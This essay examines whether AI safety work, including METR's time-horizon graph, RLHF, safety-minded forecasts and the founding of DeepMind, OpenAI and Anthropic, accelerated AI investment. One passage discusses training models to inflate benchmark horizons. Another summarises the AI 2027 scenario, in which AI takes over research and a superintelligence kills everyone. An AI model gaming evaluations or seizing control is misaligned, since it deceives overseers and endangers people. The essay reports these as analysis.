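In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, announced in *2026: This is AGI* that AGI had arrived, which they defined as AI that can "figure things out". They wrote that if there was "one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of long-horizon agents, AI systems that carry out many steps of work without supervision. Their evidence came from METR. They assumed that agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes and that this would double every seven months. At that rate, agents would be able to work for a full day after four doublings, or 28 months, in 2028. Grady and Huang extended the trend to tasks that take a human expert a year, by 2034, and a century, by 2037.

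METR warns against some of the steps in this reasoning, and the essay does not mention these warnings. A time horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent can run alone. In a list of the 2025 paper's limitations on METR's website, one of its main authors also wrote that speculating about horizons of months or years is fraught, because the tasks are self-contained and most projects of that length require people to work together.

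The graph probably did not change what Sequoia did. Grady and Huang say that coding agents such as Claude Code had crossed a threshold "in the last few weeks", which they could see by using the agents. They thank Noam Brown of OpenAI and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, among others, for reading drafts. Investors with such contacts could have learned without a nonprofit's graph that agents were improving. The graph did give them a growth rate to extrapolate, and so a date to present to other people.

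Those other people were mostly startup founders, and the essay urges them to plan more ambitious products. Nearly all its examples are companies that apply AI to fields such as law, medicine and recruitment. If Habryka is right that spending on applications speeds up AGI far less than spending on AGI research, even a large response from these founders would have a modest effect, though their companies also pay the laboratories for access to models.

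Others besides Sequoia have used the graph. According to the technology newsletter Ben's Bites, Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Wall Street investors use METR's metrics to follow AI. Rogé Karma cited the graph in The Atlantic as evidence that AI is not a bubble. That argument could affect investment, since talk of a bubble seems to have helped push AI shares down in August 2025.

There is much less evidence that the graph brought in a lot of money. In a December LessWrong post, *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) suspected "from many anecdotes" that it had influenced significant investment. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write that it "presumably" convinced many people that AI would bring good returns. They are statisticians who analyse METR's data closely, but they offer no data on investors.

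### Whether the graph does more harm than good

The case against the graph is that it mostly helps investors. A venture capitalist who learns that agents are improving exponentially can buy a stake in the companies that make them. Most other people cannot, and those who use AI every day already know roughly what it can do. If investors and AI companies keep the profits from automation while everyone else bears the job losses and the risk of catastrophe, such information makes the situation worse. Some tests avoid this problem because they encourage a particular kind of AI. For example, a test of how easily people can monitor a model gives companies a reason to make their models easier to monitor.

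This argument treats investors and the public unequally. Investors also use AI every day, and they can look at a company's revenue. If the public learns little from the graph because they use AI daily, the same should be true of many investors. Investors may still gain more from the graph than users do, because it shows a rate of improvement, which helps them decide whether to fund a data centre that will take years to pay for itself.

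A second argument is that the time-horizon graph could act like Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Carver Mead, the engineer who coined the name, said in a 1992 talk that the law had become a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. Chip companies accepted it as the normal rate of progress and invested to keep up, because any slower company would fall behind its competitors. The graph could drive investment similarly if laboratories and their investors came to treat a doubling every few months as the pace they must match.

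The comparison with the chip industry is weak so far. Chipmaking involves many interdependent firms, so a shared timetable helped the makers of machines, materials and chips plan together. AI laboratories have less need for one. The horizon had also been doubling every seven months for about six years before anyone graphed it, and it has grown faster since. If laboratories had taken the published rate as their target, they would have aimed too low. A forecast can still set a minimum, though, and rivalry may push companies above it.

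Laboratories could also try to score well on the graph for its own sake. In the outline of a post, shash42 says that just 14 prompts "ruled AI discourse in 2025" and suggests that training on cybersecurity contests would raise a model's horizon. METR keeps most of its tasks private to prevent models from being trained on them. Training aimed at the test would raise the measured horizon more than general ability, so it would hasten AGI less than the graph suggested.

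Defenders of the graph reply that it came too late to have caused much. It appeared in March 2025, so it cannot have affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet or any earlier model. The horizon of the best model has since risen from about an hour to 16 hours or more, but money takes time to have an effect because companies must first build data centres and hire people. An investment that the graph inspired in late 2025 could have contributed little to a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, and any large effect would come later.

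Companies need investors' money to buy computing power, so what investors believe about the trend can affect how capable models become. It therefore misses the point to reply that capability follows from the computing power and data that go into a model, whatever anyone believes about the trend.

The best defence of the graph is that people who want to restrain AI also use it. Nguyen and Fithian say it helped start the campaign for a slowdown, which included Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders, before the idea became front-page news in the United States in the summer of 2026. They also cite AI safety researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who compared the graph to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that shaped the world's response to climate change. Governments can plan more easily for an ability they expect in two years than for one with no predicted date. But they can also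 conclude from the graph that they must spend more to stay ahead.

### What the critics of METR's method add

METR has been open about the graph's weaknesses. A main author listed its limitations, including that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must use a computer by looking at the screen, and that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can hand over tasks of that length. METR (2026) published a correction that lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% after it found a mistake in its statistical model. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* accepts that METR was frank about how artificial its tasks were, but says it was less so about the small and biased sample of people who set the human times.

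Statisticians who reanalysed the data mostly confirm the trend but question the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph, but investors would be wrong to read every doubling as an equal step forward.

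The most damaging criticism of the graph concerns how agents perform in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compared the graph with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. Extending METR's measurements to the best models of September 2026 gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which are about 12 and 9 minutes. On that evidence, agents at the two companies still could not work reliably for 30 minutes, the starting point of Sequoia's forecast in January. Naam discusses some objections, including that employees may assign impossible tasks and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead. The 26.7-hour figure is also not METR's own measurement, since it comes from converting scores on a different index of AI ability into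 time horizons.

If Naam is right, the graph may have attracted money that investors would have withheld had they been better informed. Its influence on investment would then be larger, but each dollar would have bought less progress than investors expected, and disappointed investors may later withdraw. If the graph is accurate, investors would soon have learned the same thing from the products anyway, and the graph's main effect was to bring investment forward.

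Nobody has shown that a particular investment would not have happened without METR's graph. An internal memo in which an investor treated METR's figures as decisive would be good evidence, and so would a rise in funding after a new reading, if the model's release could not explain it. METR often publishes a reading weeks after the model comes out, and its public log gives the date, so a researcher could check whether AI companies' share prices moved on those days. Without such evidence, the graph has plausibly influenced investment, but nobody knows by how much, so it is hard to say how much weight METR should have given this effect before publishing.

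### From alignment research to ChatGPT's investors

The graph only describes AI, whereas RLHF went into ChatGPT, the product that brought the largest wave of money to the industry. If alignment research made ChatGPT popular, and that popularity brought in the money, then safety work contributed to the boom that began in 2023.

RLHF probably helped make ChatGPT popular. A language model without further training continues a text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. A public chatbot must also behave well enough to stay online. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released a science model called Galactica, then withdrew the public demonstration after three days because it produced convincing nonsense. ChatGPT also produced false statements, but RLHF had made its replies polite, and they usually acknowledged that there were things it couldn't do, so OpenAI could leave it online.

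Much of this popularity might have come without RLHF. OpenAI had used human feedback in the language models it offered to software developers since January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, and the public hardly noticed. ChatGPT added a free website with a chat window. OpenAI also trained it on example conversations that people had written, a simpler technique that could by itself have produced a usable chatbot. Sequoia later credited the "ChatGPT moment" to pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text, and did not mention human feedback. Its account is simplified, but it shows how one AI investor understood the event.

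Christiano's 2023 assessment that RLHF was not the main reason for ChatGPT's success supports the same conclusion. On this view, a popular chatbot would have appeared soon anyway, and RLHF at most made it arrive earlier. Habryka credits RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and thinks its effect was much larger.

They disagree mainly about how long a comparable success would have taken without RLHF. If it would have taken six months longer, RLHF brought forward the money that followed ChatGPT, including most of the 2023 funding for generative AI, by six months. If it would have taken only six weeks longer, because a rival was about to release something similar or because training on example conversations would have been enough, RLHF's effect was about a quarter as large. How much sooner AI itself arrives depends on what the companies did with the extra time.

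Christiano helped develop RLHF and so is not a neutral judge of its effects, but the evidence from early 2022 supports Christiano's assessment. Models trained with human feedback were on sale for most of a year without setting off a boom, so RLHF was not sufficient to cause one. It may still have been necessary, because a cruder chatbot could have been withdrawn after public criticism, as Galactica was. Investors would then have waited until somebody found another way to make a chatbot presentable, which every company with a language model wanted to do.

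### Forecasts

People who forecast AI progress for the sake of safety also tell investors when to expect large profits. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling AI much smarter than people, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay. He extended the trends in computing power and in the efficiency of AI programs, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He predicted enormous spending on chips, data centres and electricity. He also warned that nobody yet knew how to control superhuman systems and that AI labs were failing to protect their secrets from China.

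Aschenbrenner then founded an investment firm, named after the essay, to act on these predictions. His forecast drew investment more directly than METR's graph did, because he raised the money himself and readers convinced by the essay could invest with him.

It is less clear that this made AI arrive sooner. When a fund buys existing shares in a chip maker or a power company, the money goes to whoever sold them. The company benefits only indirectly, if a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise new capital. The fund's clients might also have put the same money into AI through another manager. Although the essay came out of safety research, Aschenbrenner did not call for AI to slow down in it. He wanted the United States to keep its lead over China, so some of the acceleration the essay caused may have been intended.

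Another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* with several colleagues in April 2025. It is a warning in the form of a story in which AI systems take over AI research at a leading company, progress speeds up, and superintelligence follows within months. In one of the two endings, the superintelligence kills everyone. The forecast behind the story relied partly on METR's time horizons, so METR's graph also reached readers through *AI 2027*. The forecast assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last, so that by 2027 AI could complete tasks that take people years.

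A small change in that assumption can greatly change the forecast. The researcher who listed the graph's limitations for METR pointed out that one parameter in the timelines model from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. This should make investors cautious, because a data centre that would be a bargain if the programmer arrived in 2028 could be obsolete long before 2050. But a vivid story may persuade readers more than the arithmetic behind it, and those who remember only the date will not know how uncertain it is.

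Commentators disagree about how well the scenario has held up. Naam finds that it implies task lengths more than 110 times those OpenAI and Google report from their own work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks events are running several months ahead of the scenario. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Mowshowitz relies on a November 2026 investigation in which METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Naam and Mowshowitz are looking at different quantities, since AI can speed up a laboratory's research considerably while still failing at long tasks. Mowshowitz's view is more exciting for an investor because it suggests that the leading company will pull further ahead.

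It is harder to tell whether *AI 2027* brought money into AI than whether Aschenbrenner's essay did. Its authors did not write it to attract investors, and they did not start a fund to trade on its forecasts. A reader who believed it would have had reason to buy AI shares, but also to support restrictions that could lower their value.

### Safety as a selling point

A company can also raise capital on its reputation for safety. Investors may see a careful laboratory as less likely to have an expensive accident and more attractive to banks, hospitals and governments. Safety policies can also contain good news for shareholders. In early November 2026, Cotra (2026) reported in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had told prospective investors in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. An S-1 is the document a company files before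 it sells shares to the public in the United States. The threshold is met when AI contributes so much to research that capabilities advance at least twice as fast as before. Shareholders may expect faster growth from a company that meets it, though safety researchers see it as a danger sign.

The statement is poor evidence that Anthropic was using safety to sell shares. American law requires a company to disclose important risks in an S-1, and leaving this one out could have led to lawsuits. METR's investigation that week gave the claim outside support, and Cotra thought the investigation showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had also made METR redact parts of the report, including what Naam calls the most compelling evidence. A company that saw the findings mainly as advertising would have had good reason to publish them in full.

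## The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

It is hard to find an investor who put money into AI because of a warning or a graph. The founding of a company is easier to trace, because the few people involved wrote to each other at the time and have talked about it since. People who feared AI helped to start DeepMind in London in 2010 and OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015, and both went on to make AI much more capable.

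The evidence varies in quality. A founder's 2015 email is better evidence of their motives for founding OpenAI than their testimony eleven years later, and testimony is better than an inference from which books they had read. Later recollections need particular care because several of the people involved have since become competitors or opponents in court.

### Shane Legg and the Singularity Summit

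Concern about AI risk entered DeepMind mainly through Shane Legg, who founded the company with Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer. Safety researchers had little influence on Legg's belief that AGI was coming. In 2023 he told TIME that more than twenty years earlier he had put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, an optimistic book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He was recalling this long afterwards, but the dates fit. He began a doctorate in AI in 2003, six years before the forum LessWrong existed, and called his thesis "Machine Super Intelligence".

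Shane Legg was also worried about AI early on. *Interview with Shane Legg*, an undated text by Despres that seems to predate DeepMind, lists the safety of advanced AI among his interests. In 2011, about a year after the founding, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, narrowly ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". But he thought that abstract work on safety would stay shaky until people had a concrete understanding of AGI, which is a reason to start building it. He also thought warnings could backfire, and said that an arms race might result if large companies and governments began to panic in secret.

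The safety community gave Legg and Hassabis a place to meet investors. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, its mission until 2006 was to create a friendly AI that could improve itself, so the institute began by trying to build the technology it later warned about. The New Atlantis describes a panel at the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, where Yudkowsky sat beside Peter Thiel in 2009. Thiel, a venture capitalist, was one of the young field's main funders. The LessWrong post *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists a talk by Hassabis on "a new approach to AGI" and another by Legg on measuring intelligence. These records show that the people needed for an introduction already belonged to the same small community.

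Only later accounts describe Hassabis's introduction to Thiel. According to *Ego, Fear and Money*, the New York Times history of how the AI race began, Yudkowsky introduced the two men. Hassabis then went to a party at Thiel's San Francisco house and started a conversation about chess, which they both loved. Thiel and his firm later invested £1.4 million, about $2.25 million, and became DeepMind's first major backers. *Book Review*, by the blogger millicosm, draws on *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind. It gives the same order of events and adds that Legg took Hassabis to the summit.

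Yudkowsky's help probably did more to save Hassabis time than to make the deal possible. Hassabis told the Times that he had been preparing to meet Thiel for a year, so he would presumably have found another way to reach him. The investment also needed support within Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026) credits Luke Nosek, a partner who championed it when most people thought AI was a dead end. Mallaby treats it as a lesson in venture capital, where the largest returns come from bets that other investors find absurd. Thiel had given money to the safety field, but there is little sign that Founders Fund invested in DeepMind to make AI safer.

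### Investors who wanted a voice

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, invested in DeepMind because he was afraid of AI. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) recounts that he doubted Yudkowsky's arguments until the two spent four hours in an airport restaurant in March 2009. In *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tallinn said that he later approached Hassabis at a conference and went on to become an investor and board member at DeepMind. Among investors, he comes closest to naming a warning about AI as the reason for investing, although he gave this explanation years later.

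Tallinn wanted a voice inside companies that might build something dangerous and, as he told Semafor, to "displace money that doesn't care". On the Manifold podcast, he said his main constraint was to avoid speeding these companies up, which was why he always remained a small investor. He kept to this with DeepMind, sitting out the first funding round. His fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

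These aims conflict. If DeepMind could have raised the money elsewhere, Tallinn displaced another investor and added little speed, but the company also had little need to listen to him. He had real influence if DeepMind could not have replaced his money, but in that case the money sped up AI development. By 2023 Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed". He was disappointed that the laboratories he had funded, including Anthropic, had not signed the pause letter.

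About two years after DeepMind's founding, according to the Times, Elon Musk told Hassabis over lunch at his rocket company, SpaceX, that he planned to colonize Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there and destroy them too. Musk had not thought of that, and soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. The story comes from people's memories a decade later. If it is accurate, it is a clear case of an attention hazard, because a warning about AI led Musk to fund its development.

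Musk's talk about his investment in DeepMind may have mattered more than the money. Both millicosm and *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's history, say that he boasted of the investment to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, which helped bring DeepMind to Google's attention. The Times instead says that Page wanted the company because he saw its program play Atari games. Facebook was also interested by the end of 2012, so DeepMind would probably have found a rich buyer without the boast.

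Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $650 million. Facebook had offered the founders more, but Mark Zuckerberg would not agree to their two conditions, a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee AGI. *Book review* gives another reason, that Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Either way, the founders' view of AI cost them money and affected who owned the technology. But the oversight board did not last, and millicosm calls the plan "a complete failure".

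### Why Altman and Musk founded OpenAI

The best evidence about OpenAI's founding is a set of emails that Musk's lawsuit against the company made public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them, along with others that OpenAI released in its defence. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was almost definitely no. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI".

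Altman was arguing from replaceability, the idea that if someone will build AGI whatever happens, a new laboratory changes only who builds it. His email does not mention that a second laboratory might make the first one work faster.

A month later Altman sent Musk a plan for a group of seven to ten people whose mission would be to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk replied, "Agree on all". In a November email, which OpenAI has also published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the organization released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. These private messages from 2015 are better evidence of what the two men believed than anything they have said since. But Altman was trying to win over Musk, who was very rich and known to fear AI, so he had good reason to stress safety whatever he believed.

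Musk and Altman had both read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which argues that people might be unable to control a machine much more intelligent than they are. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman praised it in a blog post in February 2015, three months before the first email. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the emails, *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, says that each of them also met Bostrom at least once that year. The posts from the time show that they knew the book, but any link between it and their decision to start a company is an inference. Their published emails from 2015 do not mention it. Musk has also said that in college, about twenty years before the book came out, he listed AI among the things that would most affect humanity's future.

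Musk wrote repeatedly about DeepMind in his emails. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought its chance of creating a true thinking machine would probably pass 10% within two or three years. In April he wrote that OpenAI's purpose was to approach AI with caution and make sure that no single company or person controlled it. So he feared Google's power at least as much as AI itself. Wounded pride may have played a part, since Musk had tried to buy DeepMind himself and lost to Google.

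Musk testified in April 2026 that he had started OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and got the idea after an argument with Page, according to Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google*. The Times describes such an argument at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, when Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. But Altman had proposed the project to Musk in May. Unless Musk and Page had also argued about this before then, the quarrel can only have strengthened Musk's commitment to Altman's idea.

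The trial did not settle what the founders wanted, because the jury rejected Musk's case on procedural grounds and not on its merits, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that after two hours a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding on May 18 and dismissed the claims. Musk had asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and for the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers had called the suit a tactic to slow a rival, because Musk now has his own AI company. Musk also needed to show that OpenAI had betrayed a charitable purpose, so his account of that purpose was part of his case.

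### How the mission helped OpenAI hire

OpenAI's ideals attracted people it could not otherwise have afforded. On December 11, 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a huge counteroffer. Later that day he reported that everyone felt great and that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote in an email that OpenAI had first offered the founding team $175,000 each and added $100,000 the day after the launch. He also wrote that one of its researchers had turned down a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory.

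Fear of AI was only part of that appeal. In the opening paragraphs they drafted for the announcement, Musk and Altman promised to benefit humanity and did not mention danger. OpenAI also did not bring many new people into AI at this stage, since its recruits came from Google and Facebook or could have joined them. It moved talent from companies that kept some of their work private to an organization that at first gave its research away.

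Within a month of OpenAI's launch, some people who worried about AI objected to its plan. On January 2, 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in court documents raised one of the main objections, warning Musk that publishing AI research openly would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup", and the founders decided to go ahead.

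### The money behind OpenAI

OpenAI announced far more money than Musk gave. In November 2015 Musk told Brockman that a figure of $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. OPB reports that he gave $38 million. According to the Times, he left in February 2018, after the other founders resisted his attempt to take control.

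In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that follows the ideas of effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. That was nearly as much as Musk's total contribution, and eight times the $3.75 million that *Timeline of AI safety* lists as Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI that year. Its published reasons resembled Tallinn's. It expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money itself. As part of the partnership, its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee safety and governance.

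The grant may have mattered more to OpenAI's survival than this reasoning implied. It covered the period between Musk's departure and Microsoft's first $1 billion in 2019, during which OpenAI urgently needed new financing, according to the Times. But no published account shows that OpenAI would have failed or shrunk without the $30 million. Altman was good at raising money, and OpenAI could easily have replaced the grant after the Microsoft deal.

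It is also unclear how much influence the money bought. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman because its members no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity. Investors and employees forced the board to back down within five days. Tallinn had been more cautious. Semafor reports that he offered to fund OpenAI's safety research and met its staff regularly but in the end provided no money.

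### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

On February 3, 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky got "many of us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI (Smoking Robot, 2023).

Altman's claim about DeepMind's funding agrees with the Times and with Mallaby. He is also the best witness to what interested him, even eight years later. His claim about OpenAI has less support, because in their published emails from 2015, he and Musk discuss Google and never mention Yudkowsky. Altman was not a neutral judge either. Smoking Robot reads the remark as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had been blaming people like Altman for humanity's coming doom. Altman's own share of the blame looks smaller if Yudkowsky did more than anyone to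 bring AGI closer. It is also hard to accept that Yudkowsky did more than "anyone else", including the researchers who made neural networks work.

Yudkowsky had long considered OpenAI's founding a disaster, writing that the launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and that nobody involved had done anything else as important in their lives. Some effective altruists have noticed that this judgment is awkward for their movement, because if the launch did so much harm, even a small part in inspiring it could outweigh the good that writing about AI risk has done.

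*Book review* explains how a second laboratory could do such harm. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into a single team, which could then take its time over safety. In August 2015 Musk and Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX and heard its plans. A few months later they were backing OpenAI, and Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, but the reviewer is not convinced. The hope of a single team was fragile in any case, because it required Facebook, Baidu and every government to stay out of the field for as long as the work took.

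### The idea, the introduction and the money

Safety-minded people contributed ideas, introductions and money to these companies. Some of these contributions were much easier to replace than others, and introductions were the easiest. Yudkowsky helped Hassabis in 2010 by introducing him to Thiel, but Hassabis had been planning for a year how to approach Thiel and was about to speak at a conference run by Thiel's friends. Altman and Musk didn't need an introduction because they already knew each other well enough to exchange emails late at night.

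Funding for AI research was scarce in 2010 but plentiful a few years later. Hassabis recalls in McDowell (2026) that his plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else left investors "quite confused". According to millicosm, London's venture capitalists would not have helped. Thiel's £1.4 million was therefore the contribution to DeepMind that would have been hardest to replace, though it came from a firm that was looking for unpopular investments. By 2015, Google and Facebook were paying individual researchers several hundred thousand dollars a year. Someone with Altman's connections could probably have financed a small laboratory without Musk, but perhaps not as a nonprofit.

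Legg got the idea that AGI was possible from Kurzweil. By 2015, DeepMind's Atari program and the price Google had paid for the company were persuasive enough that this idea required little further advocacy. A second idea, that AGI is so dangerous that the right people must build it first, was more specific to people who worried about safety. Altman's first email to Musk depends on it, as does Suleyman's explanation to the Times that DeepMind aimed to reduce the dangers, not pause the technology. Page wanted to build AGI regardless, but the second idea seems to have been essential for Musk, who had little reason to fund a nonprofit competitor to Google unless he thought Google's success would be a catastrophe.

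OpenAI also exists partly because of DeepMind. Musk invested in DeepMind after Hassabis warned him about AI, and his investment was part of the reason Google noticed the company early. Musk came to fear DeepMind because Google owned it. If DeepMind had never found its first investor, OpenAI would not have come about in this way. Musk and Altman might still have become alarmed by Google's own AI research, though probably later.

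### Whether similar laboratories would have followed

People who think the safety community had great leverage stress how few people worked in the field in 2010. In the interview *Why AGI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, Hassabis says that almost nobody was working on AI then and that everyone thought it a dead end. He told Fortune (2026) that he had expected DeepMind to have the field to itself for four or five years. Legg's experience supports this account, although founders like to remember themselves as alone and right. Many people Legg spoke to about AGI found it "completely bonkers", and Thiel's firm liked DeepMind precisely because others did not. In such a small field, one introduction and £1.4 million could make a large difference. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, which most researchers had thought was ten years away.

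Other companies soon entered the field, for reasons unrelated to fear of AI. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto trained a neural network that recognized objects in photographs far better than earlier programs. They used graphics chips made for video games, which had become cheap and powerful enough. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered them $12 million. Hinton then held an auction among Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, and stopped it at $44 million so that the three could go to Google. DeepMind, the only bidder with roots in the safety community, had dropped out early because it could not afford the price. Google had started its own neural-network group in 2011, before it bought DeepMind.

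None of this proves that another company would have aimed at AGI, because the bidders wanted better image recognition, speech recognition and advertising. But Vicarious, a startup founded in California in 2010, also aimed at AGI. Tallinn told The Cognitive Revolution that he invested in it at around the same time as in DeepMind. Thiel's firm also backed it, so its early funding came from the same small circle and is not evidence that others would have funded an AGI company. Zuckerberg was among the investors who joined in 2014, which is better evidence. Vicarious never came close to matching DeepMind, which suggests that Hassabis's ability to run an AGI company was rarer than the idea of starting one.

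OpenAI's scientific contribution looks easier to replace than DeepMind's early one. Its GPT models use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Other companies were training larger language models too. Google trained one with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) in 2019, and Microsoft trained one with 17 billion in early 2020, months before OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But these companies were also reacting to OpenAI, which had used GPT-2 in February 2019 to show what larger language models could do. Their work is therefore not independent evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI.

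The argument that OpenAI was important rests on its willingness to spend. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, an essay by henryaj, argues that effective altruists inside OpenAI worked out early how predictably language models improve with size, and that nobody would have risked hundreds of millions of dollars on training without knowing this. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer for GPT-3 when many colleagues doubted that it would work. The essay says it is not obvious that anyone else was spending millions of dollars on such models or wanted to, though henryaj admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

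Google had the researchers, chips and money to do the same, but it also had a profitable search business and less reason to risk releasing a product that makes things up. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, only about three months after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that it had lacked only the will to release one. *Book review* adds that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. So by 2022 competition between laboratories that safety-minded people had helped to start was leading to earlier releases, whatever their contribution to the science.

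If DeepMind had not been founded, a laboratory much like it would probably have appeared within a few years of 2012, when money and talent poured into neural networks. Without OpenAI, large language models would probably still have come from Google or one of its competitors, but the public might have waited longer for a chatbot. Both judgments are inferences from what other companies were doing.

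The people most likely to take the place of DeepMind's and OpenAI's founders were less worried about AI. Page thought that digital minds might rightly replace people, and Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical". If Yudkowsky had never written about AI, someone with little interest in safety might have begun to pursue AGI three to five years later. Some effective altruists use this scenario to argue that it is unclear whether their community's influence did net harm. How much the founders' concern helped depends on whether it lasted once money was involved. Google's purchase of DeepMind led to an oversight board, which was gone within a few years.

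## Anthropic and later companies founded by safety researchers

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left around the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and a group of colleagues who shared his views on safety, and in 2021 they founded a rival company, Anthropic. The founders included several safety researchers and gave safety as the company's reason for existing, whereas the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had mixed motives. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

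### The case for a safety-minded laboratory

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued mainly that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. One of these is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and corrects its own answers according to written principles. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will also need them to prove it.

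The claim that safety researchers need access to frontier models justifies a new frontier laboratory only if they could not get that access another way. That was a reasonable assumption in 2021, when almost nobody outside OpenAI could examine GPT-3's internals. It is weaker now, because METR and the British government's AI Security Institute test the leading companies' models, and anyone can download Chinese models that are closing the gap with American ones. Still, many alignment methods change how a company trains its models, which outsiders don't control.

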